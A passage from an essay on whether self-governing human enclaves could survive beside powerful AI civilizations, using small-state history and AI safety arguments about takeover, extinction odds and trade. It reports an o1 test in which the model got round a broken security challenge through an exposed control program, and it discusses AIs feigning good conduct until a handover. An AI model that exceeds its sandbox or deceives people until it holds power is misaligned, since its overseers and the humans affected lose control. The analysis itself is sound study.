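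Andorra, in the Pyrenees, has survived between rivals through a more durable arrangement. In 1278 the Bishop of Urgell and the Count of Foix settled their dispute over the valleys by sharing the lordship. The bishop, whose seat is in Spain, is still one of Andorra's two heads of state. The other is the president of France, who inherited the count's rights. Neither side could take Andorra without taking it from the other. Since 1993, a democratic constitution has left the two heads of state with mostly ceremonial powers.

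Two rival AI civilizations might also protect an enclave between them, perhaps better than human rivals could. If each could inspect the other's code or monitor its forces closely, it might believe a promise to leave the enclave alone, which would remove the reason to strike first. But powers that can trust each other can also agree to divide the land, as Poland's neighbours did in 1772 instead of fighting over it. An enclave would do best between rivals who trust each other enough to leave it alone but not enough to split it, and dissenters would have little influence over that level of trust. With only one outside power, the enclave would not have this kind of protection.

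### Being useful to the neighbour

Monaco gave up about 95 percent of its territory to France in 1861 in return for 4 million francs and recognition of its independence, and then supported itself with income from a casino. More people now work in Monaco than live there, and most of those workers commute from France. France would gain little by shutting down a neighbour that employs so many of its citizens.

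A small state can be useful to some people in a neighbouring country while costing that country's government money, so its usefulness protects it only up to a point. In 1962 French citizens were using Monaco to avoid tax, and President Charles de Gaulle responded by setting up customs checks on the border. Monaco gave way, and most French citizens who live there now pay French income tax.

Hong Kong's usefulness to China once looked like its best protection. Britain and China agreed in 1984 that the territory would pass to China in 1997 and keep a high degree of autonomy and its capitalist system for fifty years. The agreement named no one to enforce it. But in 1997 Hong Kong's economy was about 18 percent the size of mainland China's, and it gave Chinese companies access to foreign money, so Beijing had good reason to be careful. The Hong Kong government withdrew a proposed security law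 in 2003 after about half a million people marched against it.

The mainland then grew much faster, and by 2020 Hong Kong's economy was less than 3 percent the size of the mainland's. After the huge protests of 2019, Beijing imposed a security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. In 2021 it cut the share of directly elected seats there to 20 out of 90 and had officials vet every candidate. Hong Kong's relative economic decline was one cause, because the risk of damaging its economy no longer deterred Beijing as it once had. Beijing's leadership had also become less tolerant, and some protesters were calling for independence.

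China kept the parts of Hong Kong's system that it still needed. Hong Kong has its own currency, money can move freely across its border, and foreign companies still use its courts for commercial disputes. Its usefulness to China therefore protected its banks better than its voters. Britain could not make China honour their agreement on Hong Kong, but it opened a route to British residence for many Hongkongers, and well over 100,000 people have used it. A guarantor too weak to defend an enclave might still be able to take in its people, provided they still had somewhere to live as they wished.

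To rely on usefulness, dissenters would need to supply something that AI civilizations wanted and could not make for themselves, which rules out ordinary labour and goods. Unaltered humans might be of interest as a living record of the species that built the first AIs, and some AIs might value their company or judgment. An outside power might also protect an enclave to show other AI civilizations that it keeps its promises. Hong Kong's experience suggests asking whether the value of any such service would fall as the outside power grew, and whether the outside power would need the dissenters to be free in order to get it. It could, for example, preserve a living record of humanity without letting the dissenters govern themselves.

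### A rule that others enforce

The Åland Islands, between Sweden and Finland, have about 30,000 people. When Finland became independent in 1917, nearly all the islanders spoke Swedish, and they wanted to join Sweden. In 1921 the League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland on condition that Finland protect their language and self-government. Ten countries also signed a convention that barred military bases there.

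Finland has kept its side of the Åland arrangement for more than a century, even though the League dissolved in 1946. It helped that Sweden took an interest in the islanders and that the arrangement became part of Finnish law, with changes requiring the consent of Åland's parliament. People without the islands' regional citizenship need permission to buy land, which guards against the loss of land through sales that American tribes suffered. The ban on bases held up less well, and Finland fortified the islands during the Second World War.

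Tibet appealed to the same kind of rule without success. It had run its own affairs since 1913, but no major power formally recognized it as independent. The Chinese army defeated Tibet's small force in October 1950. When El Salvador asked the United Nations to discuss the invasion, Britain and India favoured delay, and a UN committee postponed the discussion. In May 1951 Tibetan delegates in Beijing signed an agreement that made Tibet part of China, and later said they had signed under threat.

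In its 1951 agreement with Tibet, China promised not to alter Tibet's political system or the Dalai Lama's powers, and not to force reforms on it. But China also took over Tibet's foreign affairs and defence, and brought in an army that the Tibetans could not remove. The promises covered only the area that the government in Lhasa had ruled. When China pushed through land reforms in Tibetan regions farther east, people there rebelled and refugees poured into Lhasa. An uprising followed in March 1959, the Dalai Lama fled to India, and China dissolved his government. The UN General Assembly passed resolutions in 1959, 1961 and 1965 calling for respect for Tibetans' rights, and China ignored them.

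Åland had a sympathetic neighbour, a public ruling and a sovereign that wanted other countries' approval, while Tibet had none of these. In a world of AI civilizations, a rule protecting enclaves would need several powers that gained from keeping it, perhaps because each expected to be the weaker party one day. Dissenters would be safer under a general rule against taking anyone's territory than under a special rule for humans, because the AI civilizations would rely on the general rule themselves and a breach against the enclave would alarm all of them.

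### What an enclave would lack

Small states and great powers are both populated by humans, and each of these protections depends on that to some degree. People in France and Monaco need the same air, water and temperatures, so France can't make Monaco uninhabitable without harming its own nearby city of Nice. An AI civilization might not need a breathable atmosphere, and could destroy an enclave as a side effect of its activities elsewhere.

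Conquest is also difficult for humans because an occupier needs soldiers, clerks and local collaborators, who can tire, desert or change their minds. About half of the states violently eliminated since 1816 later re-emerged, according to Fazal, and nationalist resistance was an important predictor of their return. The Baltic republics regained their independence after half a century. A superintelligence could run an occupation with machines that stayed indefinitely and could probably predict most resistance, so a conquered enclave would be much less likely to regain its independence.

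People in powerful countries also identify with the people their governments threaten. Some marry them, share their religion or vote to protect them. Much of the aid to Ukraine has come from countries whose voters could imagine being invaded. An AI civilization might feel something comparable if its makers had built it to care about humans, but it would not do so by default, because it would have no history of needs shared with humans.

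The differences between machines and humans could help the dissenters in one way. Human powers have fought over farmland and harbours because they all wanted them. Machines that could live in the asteroid belt might have less use for a mild, wet valley than any human empire had, and an enclave might survive there because its neighbours preferred colder places with unfiltered sunlight.

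## Would far stronger AI civilizations leave an enclave alone?

San Marino survived partly because Italy would have gained so little by annexing it. AI civilizations would have even less to gain from an enclave, because a superintelligence that spared it, or even the whole Earth, would give up only a minute share of the resources it could have. Researchers who have written about the question mostly accept this, but they disagree about whether an AI would give up even that much.

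### What sparing the Earth would cost

A very advanced civilization could surround the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere, and use nearly all its light. The Earth would freeze unless the builders left a gap for it. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, which is 150 billion metres, sunlight spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of that light with an area of πr², where r is the Earth's radius of 6.4 million metres, so its share is r² ÷ 4d².

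An enclave would need even less sunlight. Ten million dissenters with an equal share of the Earth's land, about 180,000 square kilometres, would receive roughly one part in six trillion of the Sun's output. But an enclave shares its air, oceans and climate with the rest of the planet, and a gap that lit only the enclave would leave it surrounded by ice. The outside power would have to spare most of the Earth or build the dissenters something like a very large greenhouse.

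The outside power would lose far more by delaying its expansion than by giving up sunlight. An AI civilization that expanded as fast as it could would cover the planet in industry and might boil the oceans. If it held back to keep people alive, its spacecraft would set out for other galaxies a little later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach.

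A published estimate from cosmology supports him. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach, even for a spacecraft travelling at the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, in a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years that shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of the total, which Ord gives as roughly one part in five billion, or three galaxies. A month's delay would therefore put about a quarter of a galaxy out of reach, or one part in 60 billion. The proportions are nearly the same for much slower spacecraft, though they assume that the expansion will keep accelerating.

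A quarter of a galaxy contains at least ten billion stars, and the Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the output of one. Even a month's delay in using those stars would therefore lose billions of billions of times as much energy as the Earth receives in a month, though this would still be a negligible share of the total available.

When the loss is this small, other small considerations can outweigh it. Ord notes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful launch by one part in five billion. By the same reasoning, an AI might spare humans because of a one-in-a-billion chance that some other civilization would later judge it by how it treated them. It might also kill them because of an equally small chance that they could harm it, for instance by building a rival AI.

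### Why a low price may not be enough

Some technology enthusiasts expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies by comparing them to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault has about $170 billion, and 4.5 parts in ten billion of that, the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, is about $77. Arnault will not send $77 to everyone who asks for it. He could easily buy a $77 cookie "if he wanted to", but whether he did would depend on his wanting the cookie and very little on his wealth.

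Arnault couldn't grant every such request either, because his fortune would run out after about 2.2 billion payments of $77, and he could spend $77 on far more things than that. Similarly, an AI with the resources to keep the Earth alive could use them for countless other projects of the same size, so it would need a reason to choose this one.

As Yudkowsky acknowledges, his argument shows only that the size of the Solar System doesn't protect anyone. It leaves open whether an AI would want humans to live, though he has other reasons for thinking it wouldn't.

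An AI might be content with a few gigawatts and never want the rest of the Sun. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at such an AI, because one that gives up easily solves fewer hard problems and earns less. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model searched the network, found a control program the testers had left exposed, and used it to start the target in a way that revealed the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weak evidence that an AI would want a whole star. Still, if many AIs existed, one ambitious AI would be enough to threaten the Earth's sunlight, unless the others stopped it.

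### Would an AI care a little?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the institute, made the basic case for pessimism. He argued that an AI with no concern for humans would use the sunlight and the biosphere for its own purposes, because more energy would always let it do whatever it wanted a little better or faster. From rough memory, he put the energy from burning a square metre of living matter at about ten times what that area receives from the Sun in a day.

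Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this energy was negligible. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, he thought, even a very weak preference about humans would decide whether the AI did so, and a weak preference in their favour was quite likely.

Christiano drew a comparison with human spending. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild places, helping strangers they will never meet, and showing respect to gods they don't believe in. He expects AIs' preferences to be messy too, and he sees many ways an AI could end up caring slightly about the civilization that created it. He could imagine someone putting the chance of this as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

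In a longer exchange with Soares, Christiano explained that he meant concern for weak creatures that already exist and for what they want. Humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, have some of this concern, so he saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would have none.

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals, so that it would no longer be the nature they set out to save. Christiano replied that kindness normally includes paying attention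 to the recipient, so someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will usually try something else.

For dissenters, the kind of concern an AI has matters more than the amount. An AI that cared about human happiness might conclude that altering dissenters would make them happier, and devote ample resources to doing so. An AI with the concern Christiano describes would see that they wanted to be left alone. Of the two, only this AI would have a reason of its own to allow an enclave.

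An AI with no concern for humans might still keep some because someone else would pay for them. Greenblatt and Soares both discuss the possibility that the AI later meets aliens who value humans. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save records of people's brains and sell them. That would be a kind of survival, but not one that people who had refused to live under AI would have asked for.

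Nobody has a way to measure how likely an AI is to have some small motive to keep humans alive, either of its own or because others would pay. Greenblatt puts the chance at perhaps 85 percent, while one reader who accepted the structure of his argument would not go above 10 to 15 percent. Since careful people looking at the same considerations differ this much, dissenters should not rest their lives on either figure.

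### The odds after a hostile takeover

Greenblatt combined his guesses to estimate what would happen if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. In that case, he expects about 50 percent of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent.

The extinction figure has three main parts:

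- About 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion that makes the Earth unlivable.
- About 4 come from AIs that actively want to kill people or to change them beyond recognition.
- About 5 come from the takeover itself, because killing people might make it easier to win or to stay in power.

He also expects about 35 percent of people to die, on average, in the futures where humanity survives, which brings his overall estimate to 50 percent.

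Greenblatt describes these guesses as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Christiano similarly estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill billions. But the two have thought about the subject along similar lines, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

Greenblatt's definition of death includes drastically changing a person's mind without informed consent and uploading someone who would object on reflection. Under the "on reflection" wording, an AI could decide that someone who refuses now would have agreed after thinking it over. Dissenters would want a rule that respects their actual refusal.

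### Four things an AI could preserve

An AI could spare humanity in several ways, which would use very different amounts of its resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's long-run resources, or less. Keeping their bodies alive in shelters would take more, and preserving the Earth's environment would take more still, though probably under a billionth. Each share can also be converted into a delay in leaving for other galaxies with Ord's rate of loss.

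| What the AI preserves | Rough price, as a share of its long-run resources | Equivalent delay | What dissenters would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as uploads | A trillionth or less | Two days or less | An existence as software, which many of them would consider death |
| Humans in shelters | Between a trillionth and a billionth | Between two days and five years | Their bodies, in a place that the AI built and runs |
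| A living Earth | Probably less than a billionth | Less than five years | A natural home, possibly under AI government |
| A free enclave | Little more in materials than a living Earth, plus the risk of leaving people unsupervised | No estimate | Land and a government of their own |

Most of the hopeful calculations are about the first three levels. An AI that cared very slightly about humans would presumably choose the option that satisfied that concern with the fewest resources. If uploads satisfied it, the AI would have no reason to use a thousand times more resources on a living planet, even though it could easily spare them.

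Compared with just keeping people alive, letting them make their own decisions would mostly add risk for an outside power, since some of those decisions might threaten it. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that stationing several superintelligent police AIs beside every human would take little more energy than the humans' own bodies use. Such policing could keep people alive and harmless with few resources, but it is the opposite of what dissenters want. The burden of leaving them free depends on how dangerous the outside power thinks they are, and calculations about sunlight or galaxies can't settle that.

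### Rival powers in a hurry

A loss that is trivial for AI civilizations as a whole can be ruinous for one of them. Suppose two equally large AI powers each double in size every month. If only one pauses for a month to protect the Earth, it ends up half the size of its rival, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. If those shares lasted, it would have lost a sixth of everything by pausing, rather than one part in 60 billion.

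If both powers paused, neither would fall behind the other, and each would lose very little from the delay. But they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humans would die after a takeover, because a few days' head start or some extra resources could decide a war. Greenblatt lists an industrial race that the AIs can't coordinate to stop as one of the main ways a slight concern for humans would fail to save them.

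Soares expects less of this danger because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That would spare the Earth a race, but it would also leave an enclave with no rival power to guarantee its safety. Dissenters would therefore be safest if there were several AI powers that had already agreed to keep industry off the Earth. Such an agreement should be easy to reach, because each power would give up almost nothing as long as all of them kept it.

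Greenblatt gives two other reasons an AI might fail to make a small sacrifice. It might be impatient. If it valued everything half as much for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 6 percent of what it cared about by waiting a month. He adds that impatient AIs would be more willing to make deals with humans. An AI might also never get around to making the sacrifice. Human organizations rarely do a good job of pursuing very small goals unrelated to their main work, although an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better.

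### Does trade protect the weaker side?

An outside power that gained something from dissenters would not need to care about them to have a reason to leave them alone. Economists expect even very unequal parties to gain from trade because of comparative advantage. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give an example. Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

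In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than humans at everything. Every hour its chips spend controlling a maintenance robot is an hour they don't spend finding primes, so the AI might hire people to look after its machines and pay them with something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula.

Whether an AI would gain by employing people depends on what it is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it could gain, because people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would be better off doing the work itself, taking over the world's power supply and letting people starve.

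Yudkowsky objects that comparative advantage assumes both parties will go on existing and keep what they have. The argument compares trading with not trading, but a much stronger party could also take the other's property. When cars replaced horses, it often didn't pay to feed the horses, and many went to slaughter. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to the settlers than the trade, as in the Black Hills.

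*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a condition under which a stronger party would take a weaker party's property: V − C > T, where V is what the property is worth to the taker, C is the cost of taking it, and T is what the weaker party would have produced with it. A superintelligence would push C towards zero, and T would shrink as machines got better at every kind of work. V might be small for an enclave's land, but with C near zero it would only have to exceed T.

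Dissenters would face a further difficulty that Salib and Goldstein don't discuss. Trade would protect them only if they were useful to the AIs, which might mean spending their working lives maintaining the machines whose rule they had refused. An enclave that kept to itself, as many dissenters would prefer, would have a T of zero.

### Would the AIs' own law cover humans?

Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what AIs will want and more about whether they will obey the law. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far abler robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thinks people could live long and comfortably on what they owned if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans.

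*The case for AI property rights*, an essay on Substack, makes the strongest version of this argument. It treats secure property as a focal point, a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Respect for property then doesn't depend on affection, a balance of force or even trade. If AIs took the possessions of people with nothing left to offer, they would weaken the rule that protects the AIs' own possessions.

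The United States' seizure of the Black Hills raises a serious objection. The government went on enforcing property rights among its own citizens, and farmers in Ohio did not conclude that they would be next. It could break its promises to the Sioux without unsettling anyone else's title because everyone could see whom it was treating differently. AI powers could easily draw a similar line around humans. Commenters on Soares's post similarly suggested that several AIs could divide everything among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiations. One noted that the colonial powers constantly fought each other while conquering other peoples.

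The property argument therefore works best when there is no obvious place to draw a line between those who have property rights and those who don't. If AIs ranged from very weak to very strong, with humans somewhere among the weak, a rule that let the strong rob humans might alarm every AI that was only slightly stronger than them. If even the weakest AI were vastly more capable than any human, it would have little reason to worry. AIs that could inspect one another's code might also trust specific promises and have less need for a general rule against theft. A single AI that controlled everything would need no property law.

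Even AIs that respected human property might leave dissenters worse off than Hanson's retirees. Owning land doesn't by itself prevent a neighbour's industry from heating the air above it, and Greenblatt considers industrial expansion the danger most likely to cause extinction. Dissenters would need a right to stop or prevent harm as well as a right to own things. Owners can also sell their land, as many tribal members did after allotment. When Salib and Goldstein announced their article on a forum, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights wouldn't soon own everything. They answered that it depends on whether humans can keep producing anything that AIs want to buy.

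Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have legal rights for a different reason. At present AI companies own their AIs and can shut down or retrain any that have the wrong goals. An AI with goals of its own would therefore have a reason to disable humans before they could disable it, and humans would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as another prisoner's dilemma. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Each small exchange would then leave both sides a little richer, and over time the gains from trading would exceed anything either could win by attacking. In their illustrative numbers, the most the two sides could have between them rises from 6,000 to 10,000 once they can trade repeatedly.

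They support this with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in earlier centuries have had less violence between the two groups in recent times. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. These results are encouraging, but in both cases the two sides were human, and each would have lost something without the other's cooperation.

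Salib and Goldstein say their proposal would help with AIs of roughly human-level power, but not with AIs that could easily defeat humanity and had nothing to gain from it. They also point out that humans and AIs could not simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, nobody on the other side would be left to sue. An enclave's charter would be the same kind of contract. No court could enforce it, though trade might give an outside power a reason to keep it.

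### What a negotiated handover would change

Greenblatt's estimates don't apply directly to a negotiated handover, because he excludes cases where AIs gain power by paying or trading with humans and then largely keep their side of the deal. But if the AIs broke the deal after gaining power, he would count it as a takeover, and the danger he estimates would apply again.

A negotiated handover would remove most of the deaths that come from fighting. But if the AIs broke their promises and were otherwise like the ones Greenblatt has in mind, the chance of extinction would fall only from about 25 percent to about 19, because most of the risk comes from what they would do once they had control. The larger benefit would come from dealing with AIs that keep promises. If there were a one in five chance that the AIs would break the terms, the risk of extinction would be about 4 percent. That estimate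 is probably too low, since AIs that deceived people in a negotiation might well be worse than average.

People would also have bargaining power if they negotiated before the AIs could easily win a war. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy a fifth of everything and that each side had an even chance of winning. Each side could expect to end up with 40 percent by fighting, so both should prefer any settlement that gave them more than that. For a far stronger AI, even a 1 percent chance of losing everything would be an expected loss ten million times larger than the billionth of its resources that it might have to give up to keep the Earth alive. It should readily agree to spare the Earth, and probably to leave dissenters a good deal more.

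A handover agreement could also deal with the race between AI powers. If they all accepted the same limits on industry near the Earth before any of them began to expand, none would lose ground to the others by keeping to the limits. Humans are in a good position to insist on this before the handover, while they still control the chips, factories and power stations that all the AIs need. After it, the AI powers would have to agree on limits themselves, and they might settle on terms that left humans out.

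People would eventually lose their bargaining power, so the agreement would have to hold without it. They could transfer control in stages, watch how the AIs behaved at each one, and keep some chips or power stations until the enclave had its borders, its supplies and a guarantor. This would catch an AI that was careless or impatient. But an AI that planned to break the agreement would have a strong reason to keep it until the last stage, so people could trust its good record only if they also had an independent way of knowing what it wanted.

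## How much self-government could a protected enclave have?

If the outside power signed an agreement with the dissenters in good faith and kept it for centuries, the enclave would be secure. But it would still share a planet with its protector and need things it couldn't make, and all its freedoms would depend on a promise the protector could withdraw.

### Free by permission

Since the 1990s the philosopher Philip Pettit has been developing a Roman idea of freedom, in which a slave whose master never gave an order was still a slave. Pettit (2026) argues in *Domination and Subordination* that one party dominates another when it has the power to interfere at will in the other's choices, whether or not it uses that power. It can interfere by removing an option, penalizing it, or misrepresenting it. In his example, an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government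 lets the employee speak freely at election time. Pettit writes that the employee has latitude but lacks liberty, because the employer still has control.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives an example closer to an enclave. An empire rules a colony whose people have no political rights, but mostly leaves them alone. After the colonists win independence, their own government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, independence would have made them less free, which many people find hard to believe. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the lightly governed American colonies were in servitude, because a power that could take one penny from them could also take the last.

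By Pettit's standard, an enclave would be unfree from the start, however generous its terms. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the standard to a superintelligence with a role in government and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its actions.

One could reply that every small state is also at the mercy of stronger ones. Italy could occupy San Marino in a day. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) makes a similar argument about citizens: a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any one of its members. If nobody can escape domination, dissenters have no special complaint about it.

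In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, a response to Simpson, Lovett and Pettit (2019) accept that total protection is impossible. They think a person has enough protection if she can look others in the eye without their power to interfere giving her reason for fear or deference. Law needn't provide all of it, because social norms and the prospect of losing people's esteem also restrain the powerful. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit proposes a similar test for relations between countries, asking whether their representatives can speak frankly to one another without any of them having to sound like a supplicant.

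San Marino does fairly well on that test. An Italian government that occupied it would face its own voters and courts and the rest of Europe, while an enclave's neighbour might face nobody. Domination comes in degrees, so the reply about small states shows only that an enclave would not be unique. Wood argues in *Republican International Relations* that people in weak nations can escape domination only if all nations become equally powerful or a global sovereign protects the weak. An enclave could never match a superintelligence's power, and after a handover the global sovereign would itself be an AI.

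An AI might make itself unable to break its word, which no human government can do. The encyclopedia entry describes an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over Andrea but doesn't dominate her, because he holds it on her terms. Similarly, an outside power bound by terms the dissenters had written would have power over them without dominating them.

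But Andrea can tell whether Bob is keeping to her terms, and Rost thinks human institutions have always relied on overseers being able to do this. A central bank publishes its reasoning, answers questions from legislators, and has leaders whom politicians can replace, so if one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a superintelligence, all three would fail together, because each needs an overseer who can independently judge the AI's conduct. Rost assumes a single AI and accepts that several AIs checking one another might do better.

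### Shared air, disease and orbit

An enclave would need more than freedom from outside interference to govern itself. The political philosopher Young (2005) points out in *Self-determination as non-domination* that the United States seldom interferes in Mexico's internal affairs but still constrains what Mexico can do, because the two are closely connected and unequal. She thinks peoples who affect one another need a joint body in which each has equal status and anyone harmed by a neighbour's actions can insist on negotiating.

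An enclave would need such a body most for the climate. If ten million dissenters burned fossil fuel at today's average rate per person, they would produce about 0.12 percent of current emissions. The outside power could do far more damage without burning any fossil fuel, because nearly all the energy that a nuclear or fusion plant releases ends up as heat. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, and at around a hundred times that, waste heat alone would warm the planet roughly as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide would. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than seven years.

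Heat crosses borders, so the enclave would need a say in a limit on heat for the whole planet. An equal vote might do little against a power that prepared all the evidence and drafted all the proposals. Dissenters would do better to settle in advance a few numerical limits that people can check with their own thermometers and tide gauges, such as a maximum average temperature.

The enclave would have duties too. Pettit thinks each people should have "sovereign liberties", which are choices that every people can enjoy at once without interference from the others. He excludes one-sided exploitation of shared fishing stocks and one-sided contributions to climate change or antibiotic resistance. If many humans lived outside the enclave, the outside power would have the same reason to worry about the enclave's diseases as New York had to worry about measles. Quarantining people who leave the enclave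 would protect outsiders and let residents decide about vaccines for themselves. An organism that escaped into the enclave from an AI laboratory would be a worse problem, because the enclave's doctors might not recognize it and would need the outside power to warn them.

Satellites in low orbit pass over many countries, and the enclave couldn't stop the outside power's satellites from photographing it. It would probably have to give up launching its own, since a rocket that can reach orbit can also carry a weapon. For forecasts and navigation, residents would have to rely on the outside power or go back to weather balloons and paper maps. This would be inconvenient but would hardly threaten self-government.

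### Medicine, media and cruelty

If all the enclave's insulin came from outside, its council would have that in mind when debating a law the outside power disliked, even if nobody had made a threat. Young thinks a people can accept help and still govern itself. Many indigenous peoples ask the states around them to help pay for their schools and clinics, and she argues that self-determination requires such support when a group is too poor to exercise it alone. For dissenters, the form of the help would matter as much as the amount. A large stockpile, or a drug factory that residents could run and repair themselves, would leave the outside power with less to withhold than monthly shipments would.

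Persuasion is harder to deal with. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, so an outside power could dominate the residents without anyone crossing the border. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to find and exploit human biases faster than societies can learn to resist. They also think people may need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they need lawyers to deal with courts. They draw a parallel with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and reach more people than before, though their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. An enclave's culture could likewise flourish without influencing anything beyond the border.

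The enclave's government could block outside media, but it would then decide what residents were allowed to hear. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that controls information this way gains great power over how its citizens understand the world. It would be safer for the outside power to agree to send nothing into the enclave except official notices and answers to questions, provided it kept its word. Residents could still be persuaded, since a superintelligence could probably change many minds just by answering honestly.

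The protector would also have to decide when to act against cruelty inside the enclave. If a sect there beat its children and locked up members who tried to leave, a protector that did nothing would be shielding the abusers from outside intervention. But if it stepped in whenever it saw fit, the enclave could keep only the laws the protector approved of.

Young would allow outsiders to interfere in a self-governing group when some of its members dominate others, but she wants such groups to help decide when interference is allowed. Pettit also denies that peoples have any sovereign liberty to oppress their own members, and he thinks only states that represent their people can claim protection from outside domination. Gädeke argues against him in *The Domination of States* (2016) that dominating even an unrepresentative state also means dominating its people, and that the wish to protect individuals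 cannot justify it.

A charter could reduce the protector's discretion by listing the few acts that allow intervention, perhaps killing, torture, slavery and preventing people from leaving. Someone inside would have to complain, and judges from other human communities would decide the case, leaving the protector only to carry out the ruling. But a small child can't file a complaint. Inspections would catch more abuse, but they would put a superintelligence in every home. Dissenters who refused inspections would be accepting that some cruelty would go undetected.

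A protector that cared about people might find the enclave's self-government harder to respect than an indifferent one would. Courts today sometimes order a blood transfusion for a child whose parents refuse it on religious grounds. An outside power that could cure nearly every disease would face a similar decision whenever a child in the enclave fell seriously ill.

### Institutions that stop needing people

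Kulveit and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that institutions keep serving people out of habit. They argue that people influence economies and states deliberately, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and also, less obviously, because these institutions can't run without them. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and about 60 percent of its output goes to pay for labour. States need workers to tax, clerks to carry out their laws, and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

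If AI systems did all this work, a government could neglect its citizens without losing its revenue or its army. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI being hostile, because decisions could pass to AI systems one at a time. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice, draft laws and even their understanding of existing law.

The closest existing evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. But depending on people's labour does not guarantee treating them decently, since American slaveholders depended on the people they owned. Kulveit and colleagues make the narrower claim that a system that needs people can treat them only so badly before it collapses. An AI-run system would not have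 this limit.

An enclave that ran on human labour would need its residents to grow the food, pay the taxes and staff the police, so they could bring its government to a halt by refusing. A protected enclave would also escape military competition, one of the main pressures that Kulveit and colleagues expect to push states towards AI. It would still have to police AI use inside its borders, because a firm that secretly used outside AI could undercut its rivals.

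The subsidies that Young defends could undo this advantage. A government that lived on a yearly grant from the outside power would be a rentier state, with more reason to please its donor than its voters. The outside power could instead pay each resident directly, so the government would still have to ask them for taxes. But residents would depend on the outside power for part of their income. A single grant of tools and seed at the founding would create less dependence than either.

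Residents could not use their labour as leverage over the outside power, because even a strike by everyone in the enclave need not affect anyone outside it.

### A human economy beside an AI one

An enclave of ten million would have about as many people as Cuba, which has lived under an American embargo for more than sixty years. Cuba developed its own Covid-19 vaccines, but it often runs short of ordinary medicines, fuel and spare parts. A human-only economy of that size could probably feed, house and teach its people, generate its own electricity, and make many older drugs. It could not make advanced computer chips, a full range of medicines, or many of the specialized machines its factories would use. It would have to import these, stockpile them or do without.

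A protected enclave would have little to sell to outsiders. Its exports would mostly be things that buyers valued because people did the work, such as live music or a stay in a village where people still farmed.

It is natural to fear that cheap imports would ruin every farmer and baker in the enclave. But residents would have to pay for imports somehow:

Imports = exports + gifts + money from selling land and other property

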